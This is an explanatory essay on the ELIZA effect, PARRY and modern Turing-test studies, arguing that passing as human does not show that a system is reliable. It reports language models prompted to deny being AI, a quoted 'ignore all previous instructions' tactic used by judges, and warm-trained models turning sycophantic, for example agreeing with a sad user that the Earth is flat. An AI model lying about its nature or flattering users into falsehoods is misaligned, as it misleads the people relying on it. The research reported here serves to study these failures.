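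Many later writers confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of the published conversation. Berry and Ciston found earlier drafts of that conversation with different wording. In one from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* concludes that Weizenbaum almost certainly either constructed the conversation or cleaned up a real one.

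The philosopher Peter Millican also noticed that the reply about the boyfriend is the last of four in the printed script, though it should be first if the program used them in order. He suspected Weizenbaum of cheating. The programmer Anthony Hay responded on ELIZAGEN that Weizenbaum's paper describes the choice among these four as random. Hay's own reconstruction of the program reproduces the whole conversation. The original code, which Hay and others restored to working order in December 2024, reproduced all but two places in it, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). The published conversation is therefore a fairly honest demonstration of what ELIZA could do, but it is poor evidence of how a real person reacted.

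### What people mean by the ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies sound apt. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols". *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) uses the term differently, applying it to users who believed they were talking to another human.

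A person can make either mistake without the other. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, so she did not mistake it for a person. Someone who thinks a person is typing the replies may also think that this person isn't listening. *Beyond humanism* objects to treating the effect as deception at all, since most companion and mental health chatbots advertise that they are artificial and people form relationships with them anyway. This is a good objection to the claim that users think the chatbot is human, but it doesn't settle whether they overestimate what the chatbot understands.

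### The hospital experiments

Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA for experiments. Gardner Quarton, Michael McGuire and Stephen Lorch published two papers on this work in 1967. They ran Weizenbaum's program with a script called YapYap, whose replies were much like DOCTOR's. In one exchange from the papers, which Berry and Ciston reproduce, a participant reports having been very depressed, and the program replies with a request to hear more about these feelings. When the participant explains that the feelings usually start on the way to work, the reply is a request for a little elaboration.

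Quarton and his colleagues wanted to study conversation between two parties. When both are human, each responds to the other, so it is hard to tell who caused what. A program holds one side steady, and a researcher knows every rule it follows and can change one to see how people's behaviour changes. The team regarded the question of machine intelligence as something of a nuisance, because it could distract people from what the program might teach them about communication. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* quotes them as saying that the plausible conversation "often leads to dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer".

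Original printouts from these experiments survive in the papers of the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, and the ELIZA researchers announced in March 2024 that they had been discovered. According to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, they record the only known conversations between real people and the original program. The YapYap script also survives, and when the researchers ran it, it reproduced the program's side of the conversations exactly, so the printouts are much better evidence than the published dialogue or the secretary story. But they record only what people typed, and people can answer a machine fully and seriously without believing that it understands them.

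Professionals who saw ELIZA disagreed about it. Weizenbaum told McCorduck that many psychiatrists around Cambridge were "instant converts" who urged him to develop it for therapy, while the hospital team was cautious. Jeff Barnett, a programmer at a company in California that had its own copy, remembered two psychology professors who tried the program, laughed and kept calling it perfect for showing students how not to do therapy. *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* reprints Barnett's recollection, which he wrote down decades later.

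### Garfinkel's random counsellor

An earlier experiment gave Garfinkel a reason to collect ELIZA transcripts. In the late 1950s he had invited people to try what he described as an alternative form of psychotherapy. They asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems over a microphone, not knowing that the answers were random. After each answer they switched off the microphone and recorded their thoughts.

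Eisenmann and colleagues recount that participants made sense of the answers anyway. Many said they saw at once what the counsellor had in mind. When an answer puzzled them, they looked for an interpretation, sometimes by asking another question. Garfinkel found that people were often more satisfied with random answers, and he thought this was because they put more effort into interpreting them.

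He explained ELIZA in the same way. In ordinary conversation, people assume the other person is competent until proven otherwise and try to make sense of whatever they say. ELIZA supplied half of each exchange and depended on the user's habits for the other half. On this view, the users were doing what everyone does in conversation, whereas Weizenbaum had claimed they were deluded. Garfinkel tested the limits of this by typing little more than hesitations into a similar program called LYRIC. When he typed "Well" followed by a row of dots, it replied that it understood perfectly and asked him to continue.

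Garfinkel's explanation and Weizenbaum's are more compatible than they first appear, because a habit can be normal and useful among people and still produce false beliefs about a machine. Both men also wanted to compare users who thought their partner was a human with users who thought it was a machine. Garfinkel listed this belief as a condition to vary in a 1966 grant proposal, but neither man published such an experiment.

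### Apt replies and correct answers

Of this early work, Garfinkel's experiment with a random counsellor comes closest to testing whether people notice unreliable answers. The random answers carried no information, and participants did not seem to notice. But they thought a human counsellor was replying, and questions about personal problems often have no correct answer. Their reported opinions of the advice also do not show whether they would have acted on it.

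DOCTOR poses a more basic difficulty because it asserts almost nothing. A question such as "Who else in your family takes care of you" cannot be true or false. Because DOCTOR gave no right or wrong answers, its users had no chance to show whether they could tell the two apart or would rely on the program too much. Those who thought it understood them were wrong about how it worked, but nobody asked them whether they would also have believed it about a date or a medicine.

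Weizenbaum later built a version that gave checkable answers. He had come to think a program should reveal its misunderstandings, whereas DOCTOR concealed them to keep the conversation going. His 1967 paper includes a session in which the user defines the areas of a circle and a sphere, gives the radius of a ball as 10 and asks for its area. The program has no definition of a ball, so it first proposes treating the ball as a circle, and the user says no. It then proposes a sphere, the user says yes, and it answers 1256.6359, which is correct to the nearest whole number. If the user had accepted the circle, the program would have given about 314, a quarter of the true area.

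Weizenbaum was willing to say that a program like this one "understood" what it was told, at least well enough for its purpose. The same paper includes a session with a physics tutor that Edwin Taylor, also at MIT, wrote for the new version. The tutor questions a student about how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco and eventually tells the student that the method is valid. A student who overestimated the program's understanding could have accepted a false statement about physics. A researcher could have tested for this by making the tutor occasionally approve a faulty method and counting how many students objected, but Weizenbaum printed the session to show what the program could do and reported no such test.

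## Tests of whether people can tell a program from a person

Weizenbaum never ran his planned experiment, in which people would talk to ELIZA while believing that a person was typing, but other researchers have since run many similar ones. An indistinguishability test measures whether judges can tell a program's conversation from a person's, and the Turing test is the best-known example. Each verdict is right or wrong, so researchers can count how often judges are right, which the ELIZA stories don't show. However, the judges decide only who is talking, so these tests don't measure whether people can tell if what they read is true.

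### Turing's game and its two forms

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

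Most later researchers use a simpler version, with one human and one program, in which the judge has to say which is the human. Turing described this version too. He imagined questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a man therefore has to be slow, and perhaps sometimes wrong.

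Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. In 1952 he described a version of the test with two parties instead of three, in which a jury questions a single contestant and decides whether it is a human or a computer (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, 2025).

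The two forms can give quite different impressions of the same program. In 2024, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a two-party test in which judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. The judges took real people for humans 67% of the time, so they could tell the two apart slightly (a d′ of about 0.3), though the 54% alone would suggest guessing. A two-party result also depends on how suspicious the judges are, since any program would get a perfect score from judges who called everyone human.

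The three-party form removes this problem because the judge knows that exactly one of the two is human and can compare them directly. Researchers report the program's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. The remaining share is the judges' accuracy. It measures discrimination much like the AUC does, as how often the real person seems more human than the program. A judge who guesses will be right half the time.

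### How PARRY chose its replies

The first chatbot to face a test of this kind was PARRY, a simulation of a paranoid patient that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford University built in 1971. Colby's theory was that people don't normally search each remark for hostile intentions, but that a person in a paranoid state does so before anything else. Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients …*, explain how the program put this theory into practice:

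1. The interviewer types a sentence, and the program compares it with stored patterns of words to classify it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent remarks include insults ("You are mentally ill"), talk of confinement ("You belong in a hospital") and physical threats. The program treats "Does the Mafia know you are here?" as a physical threat.
2. The program adjusts three numbers that stand for fear, anger and mistrust. Insults and talk of confinement raise anger, and physical threats raise fear. Mistrust depends on both, so it rises too. After a benevolent or neutral remark, all three numbers fall.
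3. The program picks a reply from lists of sentences that its makers wrote in advance. The choice depends on the type of remark, the topics so far and the three numbers. After an insult, if anger is high and the other two are moderate, the reply comes from a list of hostile ones such as "Do you know what you are doing?"
4. If the program recognises nothing in the sentence, it asks what the interviewer means, carries on with its current topic or starts a new one.

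The researchers made a strong version, in which the three numbers rose sharply and the patient had delusions about the Mafia, and a weak version, in which the patient was only suspicious.

Unlike ELIZA, PARRY had a mood that carried over from one remark to the next and a story to tell about racetracks and gangsters. But the role of a paranoid patient, like that of ELIZA's therapist, excuses poor answers. In one interview, a psychiatrist asked why PARRY had mentioned the underworld, and it asked what information *he* had on the underworld. The psychiatrist called this evasiveness, "common with paranoia in my experience". A few lines earlier, he had asked "How do you mean?" and PARRY had replied "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense. He remarked only that his question hadn't worked very well.

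### The tests on PARRY

That interview comes from *Validation* (1974), a draft book chapter in which Colby describes the whole series of tests. In the first, eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype. Colby's team did not tell them until afterwards that one of the patients might be a program. The psychiatrists rated each reply for paranoia from 0 to 9. The team then mailed the transcripts to other psychiatrists, who also did not know about the program, and 33 of them returned ratings. The study came out in 1972, after Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) had described it in a Stanford report, *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes*.

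Among the interviewers and transcript readers, 35 psychiatrists rated either PARRY or the human patient as more paranoid overall, and 15 of them chose PARRY. Colby considered this close enough to half to call the simulation a success. Transcripts from patients without paranoia scored almost zero, so teletyped patients did not all seem paranoid. But the near-tie came partly from averaging across two versions of PARRY. The strong version seemed more paranoid than the patients and the weak version less, so neither matched them particularly closely. PARRY also had help from an assistant, who corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached the program because a small typing error could confuse it.

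These psychiatrists were judging paranoia and had no reason to look for a machine. Colby and Hilf therefore sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one patient was a computer program, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Colby and Hilf thought computer scientists might do better because they knew what programs could do, so they sent the same pairs to 100 members of a professional association for computing. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right. Both results are close to chance, although so few psychiatrists replied that their true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from roughly 36% to 66%.

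The readers had to rely on questions asked by someone else, who had not been trying to expose a machine. Colby and Hilf wrote that the ideal judges would be experts in both psychiatry and computing who conducted the interviews themselves, and that the 1971 program "would not pass such a stringent test".

Colby then ran a control experiment for the postal test. His team made a version called RANDOM-PARRY, which used the same sentences but picked them at random. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the team posted the transcripts, again paired with interviews of real patients, to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who replied, 34 correctly identified the program, again as expected from guessing. Colby concluded that a test is weak if a random program can pass it.

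The psychiatrists noticed that the random program was strange. When Colby's team asked them to rate particular qualities, they scored it well above the patients for failing to understand language, disordered thought and bizarreness. The ordinary PARRY also scored above the patients on these qualities, though by less. So psychiatrists could see that the programs differed from the patients, but did not know which kind of strangeness indicated a machine. Someone who expects disturbed patients to give irrelevant answers won't take such an answer as a sign of a program.

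In 1979, Heiser, Colby and colleagues published a study of whether psychiatrists could tell the simulation from "the real thing". *PARRY, THE DOCTOR, and the Turing Test* (Rapp, 1990), a message to an online discussion group, summarises what appears to be the same study, drawing on a later article by Colby. Ten psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY for 30 to 60 minutes, a few days apart, and judged after each interview whether they had been talking to a person. Five of the ten correctly identified PARRY. This is a better test than the postal one because the judges asked their own questions and knew that a program might answer. But ten judges are too few for a precise estimate. Five correct answers would be unsurprising whether psychiatrists in general were right 30% or 70% of the time.

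Rapp also reproduces a conversation showing the kind of irrelevant answer a persistent judge could find. Someone asked PARRY how it would pay for rent and food outside the hospital, and it replied that it was about eight o'clock.

### The Loebner contest and other public tests

In 1991, Hugh Loebner established an annual contest for programs that imitate people, with a $100,000 prize for one that passed. According to Temtsin and colleagues, it began as a two-party test in which each contestant chose a single topic and the jury had to keep to it. In 1994, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that such restrictions removed what made Turing's test hard, which is that the judge may ask about anything, and that the prize encouraged tricks instead of progress. The organisers changed the rules for the top prize after some programs did well without showing any ability to think. They adopted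 the three-party form in 2004 and held the last contest in 2019, having never awarded the top prize.

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its makers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive odd English and gaps in its knowledge. The claim relied on Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, so a program needed to fool them in only 30% of conversations. Temtsin and colleagues object that the 30% figure was a prediction, not the pass mark. Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator did as badly against the machine as against a man.

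In 2023, more than 1.5 million people played an online game called Human or Not, in which they chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a large language model. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, report that players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the stranger was a model.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party games

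The most thorough test so far is by Jones and Bergen, who released it as a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and published a longer version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026.

Jones and Bergen tested 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom another participant was judging. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and had up to five minutes to question both. The judge then chose which was human, said how confident they were and gave a reason. The programs waited before each reply so that judges could not identify them by their speed.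 Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically contained eight messages.

All the language models received a prompt saying that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge they were human. The prompt also included the instructions shown to human players and some recent news. Some models also received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. They included ELIZA to check that judges were making an effort, since near-even verdicts could otherwise come from people clicking at random.

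| Program | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, online participants | Win rate, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When either model was given the persona prompt, judges were no better than chance at picking out the human. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human twice as often with the prompt as without it, and without it GPT-4.5 did not do detectably better than ELIZA. By the standard behind the Eugene Goostman announcement, GPT-4.5 would have passed even without a persona, and ELIZA would have come close among the online participants.

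If the judges had perceived no difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans, they would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human about half the time, not 73% of the time. They were therefore noticing a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, much as the psychiatrists noticed PARRY's strangeness without knowing what to make of it. Jones and Bergen similarly explain that judges compare each conversation with a mental picture of how humans and AI systems talk, and that GPT-4.5 matched their picture of a human better than the humans did. They add that the human players might have won as often if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

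The undergraduates were better judges than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time. Age, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use did not predict accuracy consistently across the two groups. Undergraduates who thought they had judged well generally had, but there was no such relationship among the online participants.

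### What the judges asked and how they decided

Judges in actual tests mostly made conversation, whereas Turing had imagined them asking for sonnets and chess moves. Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions and found small talk about daily life or personal details in 61% of games, and questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Judges asked directly whether the other party was human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

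Judges who typed nonsense or tried to override the program's instructions, with lines like "ignore all previous instructions", identified the human more often than judges who used other approaches. Few people tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so it's unclear how much the tactics themselves helped. Asking about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate such answers easily because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces.

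When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned style, such as a typo or more "humanly" language, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many judges said they just had a feeling. The reasons that most often accompanied correct verdicts concerned how the other party handled questions, such as always asking one back, and whether they lacked knowledge. One judge correctly picked a person who "didn't know something that any AI should know". The judge treated ignorance as evidence of being human, which is close to what Turing's wrong sum implied. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, UC San Diego's press release about the study, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes like a person's, not by displaying knowledge.

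Inattentive judges do not account for all of ELIZA's 31 wins. Some people thought it was human because it was unhelpful, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". That judge had a fairly accurate idea of how modern assistants behave, but reached the wrong answer because the program dated from the 1960s.

### Longer tests and another language

To give judges more time, Jones and Bergen ran a further study with 205 online participants and 396 games of 15 minutes each. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and ELIZA won 17%, so judges still could not reliably tell GPT-5 or LLaMa-3.1 from the humans. LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA had both done better among online participants in the five-minute games (65% and 27%). The extra time may have helped the judges a little, but drops of this size could also be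 chance.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They ran 37 three-party games without a time limit at a university in New Zealand, and all but one of the judges identified the program. They concluded that earlier claims of success came from tests that departed from Turing's rules, particularly by limiting the time. The 15-minute study makes this explanation less convincing, though much longer conversations could still have an effect. The prompt is a likelier cause. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language", in up to two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's persona used slang, and their models did badly without the persona. GPT-4-Turbo was also an older model, and judges in Jones and Bergen's games had little trouble identifying GPT-4o, which had no persona.

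The program passed in a more recent experiment, which also had no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail, because models have seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Thirty-six people each judged one game, which took between 30 and 100 minutes. Each judge sent at least three questions to a person and to the model, and compared the answers. Of the judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided.

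With so few judges, Segersven and Henttonen can't rule out that Finns have a moderate ability to tell the difference, and they had no weak program like ELIZA for comparison. They also told ChatGPT to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue. But their study answers a question that Jones and Bergen's left open, whether a model can work out for itself how to appear human. Bergen said in the press release that models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so. Instead of writing a persona for ChatGPT, Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked it to write the prompt itself. It came up with a young Finn who chats casually, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and avoids lists and "continual friendly validation".

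The Finnish judges' reasons help explain their mistakes. After each question they said which answer they thought was human and why, giving 178 verdicts in all. In 23 of these, judges picked an answer because it used colloquial Finnish. Of those 23, 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. For example, one judge asked what advice each party would give their 10-year-old self. One answer recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18, while the other said not to worry about what people think. The judge chose the second because it had a missing comma and an informal verb form.

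In earlier studies of the same design, where one group of people tried to pass as members of another, style of language was the most accurate clue because outsiders find local speech hard to pick up. Judges who relied on style in this study were applying a rule that works on people, but language models can imitate local speech easily. Verdicts based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, were right somewhat more often than wrong, as were those based on known weaknesses of language models. These categories are rough, because the two researchers often disagreed at first about how to classify a verdict. Oddly, people who had looked for signs of a personal life were less confident in their final verdict than those who hadn't.

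Di Maio and colleagues ran the test in groups, putting 17 people, most of them from computing, into three-minute chats with programs running on small, freely available models. Each chat had four participants, and afterwards everyone named those they thought were human. The programs wrote messages more than three times as long as the people's, sent far more of them and made about half as many spelling errors. The human judges' accuracy was 72%, but only half of the participants they named as human were human. If the 72% counts each participant separately, these figures imply that a judge who called everyone a program would have scored the same. The judges did have some skill that the 72% doesn't show, since they named about two-thirds of the real people.

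### Judging conversations from the outside

People often read conversations they did not take part in, for instance on social media, and can't ask questions of their own. Colby and Hilf's postal judges were in this position. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans in displaced and inverted Turing tests*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested whether such readers could tell language models from people. They had 109 students each read 50 transcripts from a set of 500, taken from an earlier two-party experiment by Jones and Bergen. The readers were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the judges who had held the original conversations.

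The readers identified ELIZA correctly 85% of the time, but they judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, and real people only 58% of the time. The original judges had thought the same version of GPT-4 was human in about half of its conversations. Some of this difference may come from the participants, since the readers were students and the original judges were recruited through social media. But both groups identified humans and ELIZA about equally well, so being unable to ask questions probably did make GPT-4 harder to detect.

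Reading more text does not seem to help people tell a program from a person. Rathi and colleagues found that readers did worse on longer transcripts, perhaps because the original judges had ended conversations early whenever something gave the other party away. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people had to pick out real online discussions from ones written by a language model. Their success depended on which model wrote the discussion, but length had no clear overall effect. With discussions of 16 posts, their accuracy was close to chance.

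Speech gives people more clues than text does. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who classified spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when a person was talking to a machine. Nine AI models that judged the same dialogues did worse, averaging 45%, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. When GPT-4 judged written transcripts, it was right only 36% of the time and mistook the best GPT-4 chatbot for a human in 71% of cases.

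## Why passing as human does not show that a system is reliable

By 2026 several chatbots had passed as human in short typed conversations. Passing shows that a chatbot is about as dependable as a human only if the person it was compared with was reliable, the judges asked about the relevant subjects, and they would have noticed a wrong answer.

### The choice of comparison person

An indistinguishability test compares a program with a particular person. If judges can't tell the two apart, this shows at most that the program is as reliable as that person on the questions the judges asked.

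PARRY was compared with a psychiatric patient who had delusions. In a transcript that Colby and Hilf published, the patient believes that the Hell's Angels, a motorcycle gang, "have a contract out for my death", and he wants to fight them with guns and knives. He would be an unreliable source on organised crime, and a perfect imitation of him would make many false statements. *Validation* reports that psychiatrists scored the patients higher than PARRY on a scale of delusions. To make PARRY more lifelike on that scale, Colby would have had to make it say more things that were untrue.

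The people in later tests were more ordinary, but researchers did not choose them for their knowledge. GPT-4.5 passed as a psychology undergraduate. An undergraduate probably doesn't know much about drug interactions or tax law, so passing as one is not evidence that a program understands those subjects.

Turing set the pass mark at how often judges identify a man who is pretending to be a woman, so it depends on how well the man acts. When Temtsin and colleagues ran the game with men and women, 16 of 37 judges (43%) identified the man. If the men had been worse actors, the test would have been easier for the program to pass, even with no change in the program's knowledge.

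Having the program imitate a more knowledgeable person solves only part of the problem. Suppose a program imitates a pharmacist, and members of the public question it and a real pharmacist about doses. Most of them don't know the right doses, so a program that confidently gave wrong ones might well pass. Passing would show that the program sounds like a pharmacist. It would be evidence of reliability only if the judges could recognise wrong answers, and it is uncertain whether ordinary users can.

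### How the two properties come apart

ELIZA and GPT-4o had similar win rates in Jones and Bergen's games, even though ELIZA contains no information about the world and GPT-4o can answer many factual questions. Someone choosing between them by win rate would have had no reason to prefer GPT-4o for a question about a date or a medicine.

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but the underlying model was the same, and the added instructions concerned only character and style, such as the use of slang. Jones and Bergen didn't measure whether the prompt also changed how accurately the model answered questions. Accuracy may have changed somewhat, but there is no obvious reason why instructions about style would improve a model's knowledge of a subject such as medicine.

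Jones and Bergen deny that the models passed through simple tricks alone, because a program that passes has seemed more human than the real person beside it about half the time. This is a fair point, and slang alone would probably not have got ELIZA very far. But the models needed skill in conversation, such as following what the judge said and replying in a suitable tone, and a model can have that skill and still get the opening date of a museum wrong.

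Knowledge without human-likeness is also common. A language model that answers every question correctly in tidy paragraphs is easy to identify.

Whether a system passes as human also depends on what judges expect of machines, and their expectations change. Some of ELIZA's recent judges thought it was human because it seemed too rude for an AI. That reasoning would have made little sense in 1966, when there were no polite AI assistants to compare it with. Jones and Bergen therefore warn that the results of Turing tests may change quickly. A program's error rate on a fixed set of questions does not depend on what people expect of machines.

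### When ignorance and mistakes help

A program can seem more human by being less reliable. Turing anticipated this in 1950, when he gave the example of a machine that answers slowly and gets a sum wrong. One of Jones and Bergen's judges said they had picked a party as the human because it "made an error", which made it feel more human. Judges who reasoned this way were often right, because a person is now more likely than a leading model to lack a piece of information.

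Jones and Bergen observe that, to pass as human, current models have to feign ignorance of subjects that most people know little about. A model that could discuss contract law, organic chemistry and medieval Finnish history equally well would reveal that it was a machine.

Much of this pretence does little harm to reliability. A typing error or a missing comma rarely misleads anyone, and a chatbot that pretends not to know any chemistry is less useful but hasn't given a false answer. But some judges asked directly whether the other party was human, and a program that answered truthfully would have lost. A researcher counting errors would mark the winning answer as wrong. In UC San Diego's press release, Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models". Temtsin and colleagues instructed GPT-4-Turbo to deny being a robot if anyone asked.

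### Models that became less accurate as they became warmer

Developers might still hope to change how a chatbot talks without changing how often it is right. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this for warmth, meaning language that suggests friendliness and good intentions. Warmth is only one part of human-likeness, since many people are cold, but companies deliberately add it to their models. The researchers scored it by how much a model's language resembled that of a friend or mentor rather than a stranger or an examiner.

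The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 ChatGPT replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer, with more empathy, informal wording and validation of the user's feelings, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

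Next, the researchers asked each model the same questions before and after this training. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, medical knowledge and conspiracy theories. Each set had 500 questions, except the one on conspiracy theories, which had 125. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human marking. They also repeated the questions with added remarks, such as ones in which the user said they felt sad or gave a wrong answer they believed.

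| Questions | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| All four sets, adjusted average | 7.4 |
| With an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| With a false belief | 11 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

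The original models answered between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the set, so these increases are large. On average, the error rate rose by about 60% of its starting value. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases and not the average. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that it is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

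Any further training can damage a model, so as a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 13 points below those of the original models to 3 points above. The damage therefore seems to come from the warmth rather than the further training, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but after the researchers adjusted for length, the average increase in error rate was still 7.0 points.

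The warm models had apparently lost little knowledge or skill. They scored about as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, one of broad knowledge and one of school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge benchmark. The training seems instead to have changed how the models balanced accuracy against pleasing the user. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a possible cause, which they did not test. In the human writing that models learn from, people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the kind manner may also learn the avoidance.

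The experiment also does not prove that warmth always reduces accuracy. When the researchers instructed three models to be warm, without further training, the effects were smaller and less consistent. All five models date from 2024, and large companies may use more careful methods. Ibrahim and colleagues think that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, might preserve both warmth and accuracy. But the experiment does show that developers can unintentionally make a chatbot wrong more often by making it sound more like a friend.

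### The case for a long interrogation by experts

Defenders of Turing's test can fairly object that he had more in mind than five minutes of small talk. He thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". An interrogator can also follow up a vague answer or invent a new question. Jones and Bergen see this as an advantage over fixed benchmarks, on which a model may do well because it has memorised answers or found shortcuts. If doctors, lawyers and chess players questioned a program for hours and could not tell it from a competent colleague, it would be unreasonable to claim that it knew nothing about their fields.

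The New Zealand games without a time limit give some support for this, since nearly all the judges identified GPT-4-Turbo. Those games lasted about 14 minutes on average. But Temtsin and colleagues found no detectable link between the length of a game and whether the judge was right, so the extra time may not explain the result. Their judges were not experts either. Turing said in 1952 that a judge "should not be expert" about machines, so the researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. Turing's condition would have allowed experts in other fields, such as a cardiologist who knew nothing about computers, but most of the participants were students of psychology, engineering or law.

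In practice, judges rarely probe for competence. Those in Jones and Bergen's games mostly made conversation, and the researchers leave tests that use expert judges or last several hours to future work. PARRY's interviewers had even less reason to probe, because Colby and Hilf kept the program secret from them "to avoid the asking of irrelevant questions". Questions about chess or arithmetic were irrelevant to a study of paranoia, but the defence of Turing's test depends on judges asking them.

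The longer a judge questions a program, the more likely the program is to make a mistake. Suppose the judge asks only factual questions and knows all the answers, and the program gets one question in five wrong. The chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.8⁴, or 41%, over four questions and about 1% over 20. The defenders are therefore right that long questioning by a knowledgeable judge would expose an ignorant program. However, spotting an error does not settle who is human, because the person in the other chat also makes mistakes.

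The more serious difficulty is that a current model might fail because it knew too much. In the UC San Diego press release, Bergen notes that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people can. An expert panel would soon suspect a contestant who gave good answers to the cardiologist, the tax lawyer and the chess player alike. To pass, the model would have to copy one person's gaps as well as their knowledge. A pass would then be good evidence that it could match that person on the subjects the panel covered, but a failure would provide little evidence about its reliability. Besides, the evidence of competence would come from experts checking the answers, which they could do without a human contestant.

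### Colby's criticism of his own method

Colby thought that asking judges to pick out the machine was a poor way to evaluate a program, even though PARRY had done well by that standard. After the random version of PARRY passed, he called this test "too low a hurdle". In *Validation*, he also criticizes Turing's design because nobody is an expert on how womanly a typed answer is, the judge can give only one of two verdicts, and a man's talent for deception confuses the results.

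Colby's main complaint was that the test result taught him so little. He could not use the psychiatrists' chance-level guesses to improve PARRY. Even if a large group of expert interviewers had identified PARRY as a program, he would still have had to find out how they had done it and what he should fix.

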